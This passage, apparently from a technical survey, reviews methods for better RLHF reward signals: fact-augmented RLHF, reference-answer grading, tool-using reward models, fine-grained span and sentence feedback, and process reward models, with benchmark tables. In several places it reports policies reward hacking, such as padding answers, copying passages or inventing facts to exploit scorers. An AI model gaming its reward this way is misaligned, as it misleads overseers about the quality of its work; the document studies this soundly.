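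Fact-RLHF also penalizes the policy for picking the wrong option in a yes/no or multiple-choice question with a known answer. It penalizes length too, because Sun and colleagues had noticed that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

The table compares versions of a policy with 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and higher is better on all of them. MMBench is multiple-choice, and POPE asks whether particular objects are in the image. GPT-4 graded the answers on the other two. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality as a percentage of the score for GPT-4's own answers, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations.

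| Training after fine-tuning | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 7-billion reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 13-billion reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF, 13-billion reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench came from the larger reward model, which added 5.6 points, while Fact-RLHF added 0.7. On MMHal-Bench, ordinary RLHF did not improve the score with either reward model, but Fact-RLHF raised it from 1.8 to 2.1. Sun and colleagues explain that under ordinary RLHF the policy got more reward by writing longer answers that were no more accurate.

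If that explanation is right, the length penalty alone might have produced some of the gain. The last row of the table adds the captions and both penalties, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench. The penalty for wrong choices could similarly explain the 2.5-point gain on MMBench, although the score on POPE fell. Measuring the effect of the captions would require a version with the penalties but no captions. The experiment supports only the combination of captions and penalties, and MMHal-Bench has just 96 questions.

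Sun and colleagues also used the finished reward model to filter LLaVA's training data. They removed between 30% and 70% of the data and fine-tuned on the rest. The resulting models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, barely above the 81.0 of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, and their scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because filtering never shows the policy what to avoid, and that the reward model may also not have been good enough.

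### Scoring against a known answer

A judge can assess claims about an image it cannot see if it has a good reference answer. Sun and colleagues graded MMHal-Bench with a text-only version of GPT-4, giving it the names of the objects in each image and a human-written answer. In a check on two models' answers, its verdicts on whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human judgements 94% of the time.

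Developers use known answers in this way to train models that solve mathematical and logical problems. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual reward as R(q, r), where q is the question and r the response. With a reference answer g, the reward becomes R(q, g, r), and the scorer only has to decide whether r agrees with g instead of solving the problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives a prompt for this, in which a language model reads q, g and r and returns 1 if the response is correct or 0 if it is incorrect.

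Checkers make errors even on this easier task. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had at least two people check every label. A widely used program for comparing mathematical answers was right 85.6% of the time when the answer was a number, but only 51.6% when it was free text, which is close to guessing. Across all answer types, GPT-4o was right 93.2% of the time, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 95.9% of the time.

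They then built a harder test from cases on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it. A checker that rejected every response would have scored 70.9%, because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong. Training for the task helps a great deal here. CompassVerifier-3B, a small model built to check answers, scored 84.6%.

Most requests to a chatbot have many good answers, so a scorer can't just check whether a response matches a reference answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a reference still helps. They asked 11 language models to choose the better of two answers on five datasets with human labels. The models averaged 73.7% accuracy with the best prompt that had no reference, and 79.1% with a reference answer, usually written by GPT-4o.

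The instructions for using the reference mattered as much as the reference itself. Two earlier prompts that include a reference but little guidance on how to use it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Shi and colleagues' prompt has the judge check facts against the reference and mark down material that goes beyond it. Judges that wrote their own reference answers gained almost nothing, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the stronger model's knowledge.

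Shi and colleagues also trained policies this way. They first fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then compared its own answers with one another, using the references as a guide, and its choices became preference pairs for DPO. This second stage added an average of about 20 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks. The same procedure without the references scored only 5.3 and 3.6 points lower, so most of the gain didn't depend on them. With the references, the method did about as well as DPO with ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model of similar size, which makes it a useful substitute for developers who have good answers but no preference labels.

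References should help most when a question has a definite answer. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that they significantly improve the scoring of answers to legal questions, and suggests this is because statutes and precedents leave less room for different good answers.

A reference can also slow reward hacking, though the evidence is thin. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on emotionally supportive conversation, a policy trained on a reward model's raw scores began to exploit them after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was instead the probability that the answer beat a fixed reference answer, the exploitation began after about 4,000. But a probability can't rise above 1, while a raw score can keep climbing, so the delay may have come partly from that cap, which could be imposed without a reference.

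When the reward comes from comparison with a reference text, it depends on how good the reference is relative to the policy, so a fixed set of references can't suit a policy that keeps improving. *Writing-RL* (2025), a study of training for long-form writing, used this kind of reward. When the references were weak, the policy soon beat nearly all of them and had nothing more to learn from them. When they were very strong, the policy rarely won early in training, and learning became unstable.

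### Wrong, incomplete and missing references

Reference answers usually fail by being too narrow. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language model's grades with human grades on legal questions that have official answers. The two sets of grades agreed in 88.3% of cases. The model rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. It rejected 15% of all the answers that people accepted, including some that were accurate but less specific than the official answer.

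*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same imbalance for general knowledge questions. Among 624 answers, grading against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that reference grading had marked wrong but people had judged correct, judges with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that received retrieved facts gave between 0.65 and 0.78. On this evidence, graders can trust a match with the reference but need a second check when an answer doesn't match.

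On hard cases, judges can instead err by accepting wrong answers, as larger models tended to do in Yan and colleagues' harder test. This is the more dangerous error in training because it encourages reward hacking. A judge that rejects too many answers wastes correct ones and pushes the policy towards the wording of the reference.

A reference may also contradict what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and asked language models to grade by them. The models often ignored the reference and graded by what they had learned, and common changes to the prompt did not fix this. Ignoring a wrong reference does no harm, but a reference is most valuable when it is right and the judge is mistaken. A judge that has learned that the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1934 may mark down the correct answer, 1931,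 even when the reference gives that date. Themis, by contrast, mostly followed altered tool results in the test by Li and colleagues, perhaps because its training had included many examples of scoring from tool results.

Many tasks have no reference. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with a reward that needs no answer key. The model's score on MATH500, a standard test, rose by 4.65 points, the same as with the answer key. Random rewards can sometimes improve Qwen models, but a control run ruled out that explanation for the gain. On 1,758 training problems that the original model mostly got wrong, the model still improved, but by less than with the answer key. The reward was also overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. A reference therefore matters most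 on problems that the model can't yet solve.

Nobody can write an ideal answer for tasks such as virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. Without an ideal answer, even a rubric (a list of criteria for the answer) is difficult to write, so *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) bases the reward on the errors that a judge lists in the picture.

### Adding the verdicts of separate checkers

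A developer may not have a reference for each prompt but may know which kinds of error the reward model tends to miss. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, chose two, factual mistakes and broken formatting instructions. Their system, RewardAgent, keeps ArmoRM as the base reward model and adds a checker for each. The final score is

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y).

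Here r_RM is the base model's score for answer y to prompt x, a_i is the score from checker i, and λ and the w_i are weights, all of which Peng and colleagues set to 1. The sum includes only the checkers chosen by a *router*, a language model that reads the prompt and decides whether to check facts, instructions, both or neither.

The fact-checker compares two answers at a time:

1. It identifies the main factual difference between them.
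2. It writes a search query about that difference.
3. It gathers evidence, either from Google or from what a language model has memorised.
4. It gives each answer a score for accuracy in the light of the evidence.

RewardAgent needs far fewer searches than a checker that verifies every claim. If two answers contain 20 claims each and the checker makes up to three searches per claim, it may need 120 searches. RewardAgent can often use just one, because an error that both answers share doesn't affect which is better.

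The other checker lists the strict requirements in the prompt, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It writes a short Python function to test each one and runs it on the answer. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Each requirement scores 1 or 0, and the checker returns the average.

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on three sets of answer pairs: chat pairs from RM-Bench, knowledge questions from JudgeBench, and their own IFBench, whose 444 pairs test formatting and other requirements. On its own, ArmoRM chose the better answer 56.5% of the time on average. RewardAgent reached 72.5% with GPT-4o mini running the checks and 63.2% with small open models running them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 69.1% without any checkers, and on JudgeBench it scored 74.4%, compared with 68.2% for RewardAgent.

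In the version that scored 72.5%, the fact-checker relied on GPT-4o mini's own knowledge instead of looking things up. GPT-4o mini scored only 45.9% when it judged the pairs directly, so the separate steps gave the same model a much higher score.

The ablations confirm this. Peng and colleagues replaced a checker with a single score from the same language model, which kept a second score but removed the checking procedure behind it. They also tried perfect routing, which always chooses the checker that suits the benchmark. In the table, RM, Judge and IF are the three benchmarks, and the figures are percentages.

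| Version | RM, GPT-4o mini | Judge, GPT-4o mini | IF, GPT-4o mini | RM, open models | Judge, open models | IF, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Single score for facts | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Single score for instructions | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Single scores for both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
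| Perfect routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 19 points without the proper fact-checker, and accuracy on IFBench fell by 15 without the instruction checker. The effect on IFBench is the clearest case of new evidence, because running a program can determine whether an answer has 300 words. On pairs where the worse answer broke only one requirement, ArmoRM chose correctly 59.5% of the time and RewardAgent 78.0%.

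### Noisy searches, wrong routes and mismatched scales

When Peng and colleagues let the fact-checker use Google, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.3%. Most of the loss was on JudgeBench, where accuracy dropped from 68.2% to 60.7%. The version with open models also fell slightly overall, from 63.2% to 62.5%, getting worse on RM-Bench but better on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that some search results were noisy or irrelevant, and leave a detailed analysis to later work.

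A search could do harm. A query about the bridge might return the year construction began, or the opening date of another bridge with the same name. In the final step, the model is asked to score the answers by the evidence supplied, so a misleading result can override a fact the model had recalled correctly. A search is worth making only if its results are more reliable than the model's memory, which is hard to achieve for a model as strong as GPT-4o mini.

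Routing errors lowered accuracy even more in the version with open models. Perfect routing raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%, slightly above the GPT-4o mini version with perfect routing. The fact-checker was evidently good enough, and the system lost 20 points by calling the wrong checkers. A developer who knows what kind of prompts to expect can avoid these errors by choosing the checkers in advance.

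The sum has its own weakness, because it treats a point from the base model as equal to a point from a checker. In the earlier bridge example, the base model gave the polished wrong answer 1.2 and the plain right one 0.4. If the fact-checker gives them 0 and 1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.4, and the right answer wins. If the base model had given the wrong answer 1.9, that answer would have won despite failing the check. The spread of a reward model's scores depends on how it was trained, so a checker weight of 1 can decide the ranking with one base model and barely affect it with another.

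Peng and colleagues describe factuality scores between 0 and 1, but the prompt in their appendix specifies a scale of 1 to 10. Without rescaling, the fact-checker's score would far outweigh the base model's. The instruction checker's score can count for too little, because an answer that breaks one of five requirements loses only 0.2, which slightly more polished writing could offset. Peng and colleagues mention adjusting the weights for each prompt as future work.

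RewardAgent nevertheless chose better answers than ArmoRM in best-of-N tests (N = 32) on factual questions from TriviaQA and on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and CELLO. It did so even when GPT-4o wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-4o mini ran the checks.

Peng and colleagues then used the version with open models to label preference pairs and trained Zephyr-7B on those pairs with DPO. The answers in the pairs came from either UltraFeedback or Zephyr itself.

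| Source of the DPO pairs | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback answers, ArmoRM labels | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback answers, RewardAgent labels | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Zephyr's answers, ArmoRM labels | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr's answers, RewardAgent labels | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

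When the policy was trained on Zephyr's own answers, RewardAgent's labels led to higher scores than ArmoRM's on all four benchmarks, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. With the UltraFeedback answers, the only clear advantage was on TriviaQA. Training on ArmoRM's labels made the policy worse at TriviaQA's factual questions than it had been before DPO. RewardAgent's fact-checking prevented that loss but raised the score by at most half a point above that starting level.

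Peng and colleagues did not try PPO, citing its cost. Their fact-checker would also need changes first, since it works by comparing two answers.

### Using tools to label the training pairs

If developers run the tools while labelling pairs, an ordinary reward model can learn from the better labels without a search each time it scores an answer. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how much tools improve the labels. In their system, a language model decides whether to check an answer with a web-based fact-checker, a code interpreter or a mathematics checker. It then runs the chosen tools and uses their results to pick the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system keeps the label from an ordinary language-model annotator.

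The largest gains were on difficult programming problems, where accuracy rose from 38% to 72% with the strongest annotator prompt and from 31% to 71% with the older GPT-3.5. The starting figures were low partly because Findeis and colleagues took all the wrong solutions from GPT-4 and the right ones from an existing dataset. The annotators were also GPT models and systematically preferred GPT-4's code, a bias that running the code removed.

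To test judgments of long factual answers, Findeis and colleagues took pairs of similar texts and added one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, to one text in each pair. GPT-4o picked the better text 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% with tools. A more detailed prompt, which also asked the model to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. A better prompt could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of searching. Human annotators were right in about 77% of the cases where they did not declare a tie.

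Search worked here although it had hurt RewardAgent. One likely reason is that a single search is often enough to check a planted date or name, but not every knowledge question. The fact-checker also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own before searching, though it still relies on the language model to judge the quality of the results.

The results on mathematics conflict. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools did better than every version with tools, and accuracy with tools stayed around 56%. On RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems, tools raised accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6% with the same prompt.

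Tools lowered label accuracy on easy programming tasks by up to 9 points. Annotators with GPT-4-level models were already more than 97% accurate on these tasks, so they had little room to improve, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that running code added noise. On general chat and safety prompts, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, largely because the system used no tools on 74% of them.

They examined 30 of the errors on these chat and safety prompts. In 9 cases, the system chose an unsuitable tool. For example, when a request was dangerous, it sometimes checked the facts in both answers and picked the more accurate one, even though the refusal was the right choice. In 18 cases, including 6 of those 9, the ordinary annotator was also wrong, so the tools had failed to help.

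When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of the four datasets they tried, and it often stopped following the required output format. They also ran Themis on their data, and it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing, though they say their setup may have been at fault. They advise restricting each tool to a narrow range of tasks where it is very likely to help, and trying a better prompt before adding any tools.

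## Human labels on spans, sentences and reasoning steps

Tools and reference texts can supply facts that the annotator or reward model lacks, but a preference between whole answers still doesn't show which part of the worse one was wrong. Researchers have tried to fix this by collecting labels on parts of an answer, such as clauses, sentences or steps in a calculation.

Human labels on spans, sentences and reasoning steps can help in two ways. They give the reward model information about what was wrong, and they let developers place the policy's reward close to the words it is for. An ordinary reward model gives one score after the last word, so when a long answer scores badly, PPO needs many more samples to separate the words that lowered the score from those that were fine.

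### Three types of error and three scorers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, developed a method called Fine-Grained RLHF. Their main test used ambiguous factual questions that need an answer of several sentences. The policy, T5-large, received each question together with Wikipedia passages that contained the necessary information. Annotators looked for three types of error in its answers:

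1. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which they highlighted.
2. Facts that the passages contradict or do not support, which they also highlighted.
3. Missing information, which they judged for the answer as a whole.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model scores every sub-sentence, which ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of a sentence. It returns +1 if it finds no error and −1 otherwise. The factuality model does the same for whole sentences, with the passages as extra input. The completeness model returns a single score for the whole answer and is trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss.

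The reward for the token at position t combines all three:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β log(π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)).

R_k(x, y, j) is the score that scorer k gives segment j of the answer, and T_jk is the position where that segment ends. The term 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each score counts once, at the end of its segment. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, where a_t is the token at position t and s_t is everything before it. The weights w_k were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

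Suppose a user asks who designed the bridge in the earlier example and when it opened, and the answer contains the sentence "A railway engineer designed the bridge, and it opened in 1934." Both clauses are relevant, but the date is false. Ignoring the drift penalty, the policy receives +0.3 at the comma. At the full stop it receives −0.2, which is +0.3 for the second clause and −0.5 for the false fact. With the right date, the reward at the full stop would have been +0.8. The completeness reward comes after the last word of the answer.

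The penalty falls at the end of the sentence, and would fall there even if the error were in the first clause. The false sentence scores 0.1 overall because the rewards for its two relevant clauses outweigh the penalty for the wrong date.

### Running the same toxicity scorer after every sentence

Wu and colleagues first tried frequent rewards on a simpler task that needed no new labels. They trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without becoming toxic. The reward model was Perspective, an existing detector that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward, equal to 1 minus the score of its finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's score before that sentence minus its score after it.

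The two schemes rank finished texts in the same order because their totals always differ by 1. Suppose toxicity is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after three successive sentences, and an empty text counts as 0. The sentence rewards are then −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5, while the whole-text reward is +0.5. Timing matters, though, because the policy trained on sentence rewards gets its penalty right after the offending sentence.

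The original model had a toxicity of 0.192, measured as the worst of four samples per prompt and averaged over prompts. Training with the whole-text reward lowered it to 0.130, and training with sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081. The model trained with sentence rewards also wrote more fluently by an automatic measure, and its toxicity fell faster during training.

This is a large effect for texts of at most 48 tokens, but the two policies differed in more than their reward. Wu and colleagues tuned them separately, and the drift penalty ended up three times as strong for the whole-text reward. Perspective also served as both the reward and the test, so reward hacking would not show up in these figures. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can get part of the benefit of fine-grained feedback without new labels by running an existing scorer more often.

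### Labelled errors compared with overall preferences

For the question-answering task, Wu and colleagues built a dataset, QA-Feedback. They fine-tuned the policy on 1,000 human-written answers, then collected feedback on its answers to about 2,800 other training questions. The same annotators also gave ordinary preferences for comparison. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question, while writing a good answer takes about fifteen.

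The times per question match because annotators closely read and corrected one answer for the error labels, but compared four answers, which make six pairs, for the preferences. The error labels also required somebody to define the error types first and find people who could apply them. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 submissions to a qualification test and kept 15 annotators.

On held-out data, the relevance scorer was right 69.6% of the time and the factuality scorer 77.8%. The completeness scorer chose the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary reward model predicted the annotators' overall preference only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as support for their view that judging overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective.

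The last two figures are not directly comparable, however. A program, rather than annotators, compared answers for completeness to produce the training pairs. It checked how far each sampled answer drew on the same passage sentences as the annotator's corrected version. Such rule-based labels are easier to predict than people's opinions.

An accuracy of 57.2% is also poor for a preference model, since InstructGPT's reward models reached about 70% on their own annotators' choices. The policy trained on preferences was therefore a weak competitor, yet Fine-Grained RLHF beat it only narrowly. Annotators rated the fine-grained policy's answers better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. If this comparison used the same 200 test questions as the rest of the human evaluation, that is 61 wins against 49 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce.

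The results on specific errors are clearer. The fine-grained policy gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors, and less of its text was irrelevant. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance and repetition. The annotators who had supplied the labels also did the evaluation, using the same definitions of error, so they measured exactly what the fine-grained policy had been trained on.

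Wu and colleagues changed both the labels and the placement of the reward. The preference policy received one score at the end of each answer, while the fine-grained policy received many scores along the way. Training a third policy on the sum of the three scorers' outputs, given at the end of each answer, would have separated the two effects. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the error labels themselves contributed, and the toxicity result suggests that placement accounts for some of the gain.

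### Competing rewards and uncertain boundaries

Separate scorers can also reward conflicting behavior in the policy. Wu and colleagues removed each scorer in turn and retrained the policy. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of segments the scorers marked as error-free, and completeness is an average score.

| Scorers used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
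|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance scorer, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, so its answers were very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factuality scorer, it answered directly but ignored the passages and invented facts. Both are familiar forms of reward hacking, and each scorer discouraged a behavior that the others encouraged.

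The balance depends on the weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average answer length from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences judged factual from 76% to 86%. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage because a developer can tune the policy for different users. But someone has to choose the weights, whereas annotators who compare whole answers make that trade-off themselves.

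Human labels are also imprecise about where errors begin and end. Two annotators labelled each of 300 answers and seldom marked exactly the same span, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or repetitive, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues chose the size of their segments for this reason. Agreement on completeness was 85%, but annotators found 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would already agree 62.5% of the time.

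### Labels on steps of reasoning

The solution to a mathematical problem already comes in steps, and each step is usually right or wrong. A process reward model scores every step, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. With y_i = 1 for a correct step, y_i = 0 for a wrong one and r_i for the model's score between 0 and 1, the usual training loss is

loss = −Σ_i [ y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i) ].

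r_i is the estimated probability that the step is correct, so unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it can be interpreted on its own. To rank solutions, developers take the lowest step score or multiply the step scores together. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.3 using the minimum and about 0.19 using the product, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score with either method.

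Early work relied on human labels. Uesato et al. (2022) found that process and outcome reward models gave similar results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clear advantage for process reward models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and its labels were released publicly as PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) suggests that the results differ because GSM8K solutions have fewer steps. An outcome label provides more information about each step when there are only a few.

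Labelling steps requires annotators who can follow the mathematics, and they are expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced them with a procedure that needs only the known final answer to each problem:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model finish the solution from that point eight times.
3. Count how many of the eight attempts reach the known answer.

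If three of the eight succeed, the step's soft label is 3/8 and its hard label is 1, because a single success is enough. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, using about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

They then used the reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions. On 500 MATH problems, it chose a correct solution 44.5% of the time for a policy based on LLaMA2-70B, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for taking the most common answer. Its lead over the outcome model was 2.3 and 1.7 points with two other policies. On GSM8K, the leads were between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

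The step scores also helped in training. PPO with the outcome model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 81.8%, and PPO with a reward after each step raised it to 84.1%. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the outcome model and to 33.0% with step rewards. As in Fine-Grained RLHF, the better policy was trained with both different labels and more frequent rewards, so its lead of about two points can't be attributed to the labels alone.

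### What sampled continuations get wrong

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tried this labelling method at a larger scale, with about 500,000 problems. Their reward models were no better than a simple majority vote at choosing among eight solutions, and much worse at finding errors than a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

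To find out why, they trained models on four sets of labels and tested each model in two ways. Best-of-8 measures how often the solution the model picks from eight has the right final answer, averaged over seven sets of problems. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that every step is right. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

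| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. They came only from MATH problems, yet the advantage was just as clear on olympiad problems. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same solutions and differ only in the labels.

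Zhang and colleagues argue that sampled continuations don't measure whether a step is correct, because the label records whether the solution can still reach the right answer. Suppose a step claims that 7 × 8 = 54. If one of eight continuations corrects the error and reaches the right answer, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. On a very hard problem, all eight continuations may fail after a correct step, and that step gets a 0.

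The results on OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench, show both kinds of damage. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data approved nearly everything and found the first error in only 7.4% of flawed solutions. The model trained on the new sampled labels found it in 12.7%, but also flagged errors in 59% of the solutions that had none. When a language model labelled the same steps instead, false alarms fell to 3%.

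Best-of-8 gave almost the opposite ranking, which is a problem because most earlier papers relied on such tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that policies often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and more often on harder problems. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a reward model is penalized for correctly giving it a low score. On 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the released Math-Shepherd model found the error 14% of the time on average, and a model trained on PRM800K found it 38% of the time.

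Several public process reward models had shifted towards judging the outcome rather than each step. In four of them, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest score on the final step, where the answer usually appears. Developers who tune a process reward model on best-of-N may spend more to build it and still get a model that mainly judges outcomes.

### Combining sampled labels with a judge

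Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution only if the sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The filter saves training time but no labelling effort, since both methods must process every solution before it can run.

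Hard and soft labels performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues reason that a step is either correct or not, so labeling a correct step 0.375 only blurs the distinction. Requiring more successes for a positive label made the results worse.

Their finished model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 56.5 scored by a model trained on human labels. It also beat the larger model that served as the judge, which scored 61.2 when prompted directly. Human step labels can therefore be replaced, at least in mathematics. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9, so written criticism by a strong model is a serious alternative to a trained step scorer.

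Step labels helped only slightly in choosing answers. The largest process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 69.3% on best-of-8, compared with 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size and 66.2% for majority vote. The difference was much larger on ProcessBench, where the process model scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. Developers may not need step labels if they only want right answers, but the labels help a great deal if they want sound reasoning.

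Step labels remained scarce after this work. *R-PRM* (2025) still described their quality and quantity as an unsolved problem, and some researchers have tried to derive step scores from labels on whole answers instead. Tests have become more detailed. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, which records the type and location of each error, and MR-Ben, which extends the search for the first wrong step to subjects such as medicine and biology.

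### Rewriting the parts that annotators dislike

Most writing can't be divided into steps that are right or wrong, and people can reasonably dislike different parts of it. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers about a document, and to tick reasons from a list. The model that wrote the answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next formed a preference pair.

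These pairs avoid much of the ambiguity in an ordinary comparison. In the bridge example, the two answers differed in length, polish and accuracy. If an annotator highlights "1934" and the model changes only the date, the new pair isolates the mistake, as long as the rewrite is correct.

Annotators spent an average of 419 seconds on two answers when they only chose the better one, and slightly longer, 455 seconds, when they also marked spans and gave reasons. The longer task could yield about ten pairs instead of one. The final dataset had 277 annotated answers with 1,303 disliked spans.

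CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same model on several kinds of pairs and had people and GPT-4 compare the results. The table gives Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
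| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The full set of edits scored 169 points above ordinary comparisons, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 73% of the time. But the human ratings come from only 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap is 4 to 247 points. The GPT-4 judge gave a similar order with much narrower intervals. The last three rows are too close to rank with either set of ratings, so one pair made from the original and the final rewrite may be as good as a chain of small edits.

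The baseline was at a disadvantage here too. Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning when they trained reward models on fewer than about 2,000 ordinary comparisons, and this policy had only 277. The study therefore shows that detailed feedback is useful when data is very scarce, but provides less evidence about training with tens of thousands of pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues also didn't test rewrites without human highlights. The model might have improved its answers almost as much by looking for faults itself, in which case most of the improvement would come from the rewriting rather than the highlights.

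Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so a missing highlight doesn't mean approval. That is a fair defence when the highlights are used for rewriting. Incomplete marking would be a bigger problem for scorers like those in Fine-Grained RLHF, which treat unmarked text as free of error.

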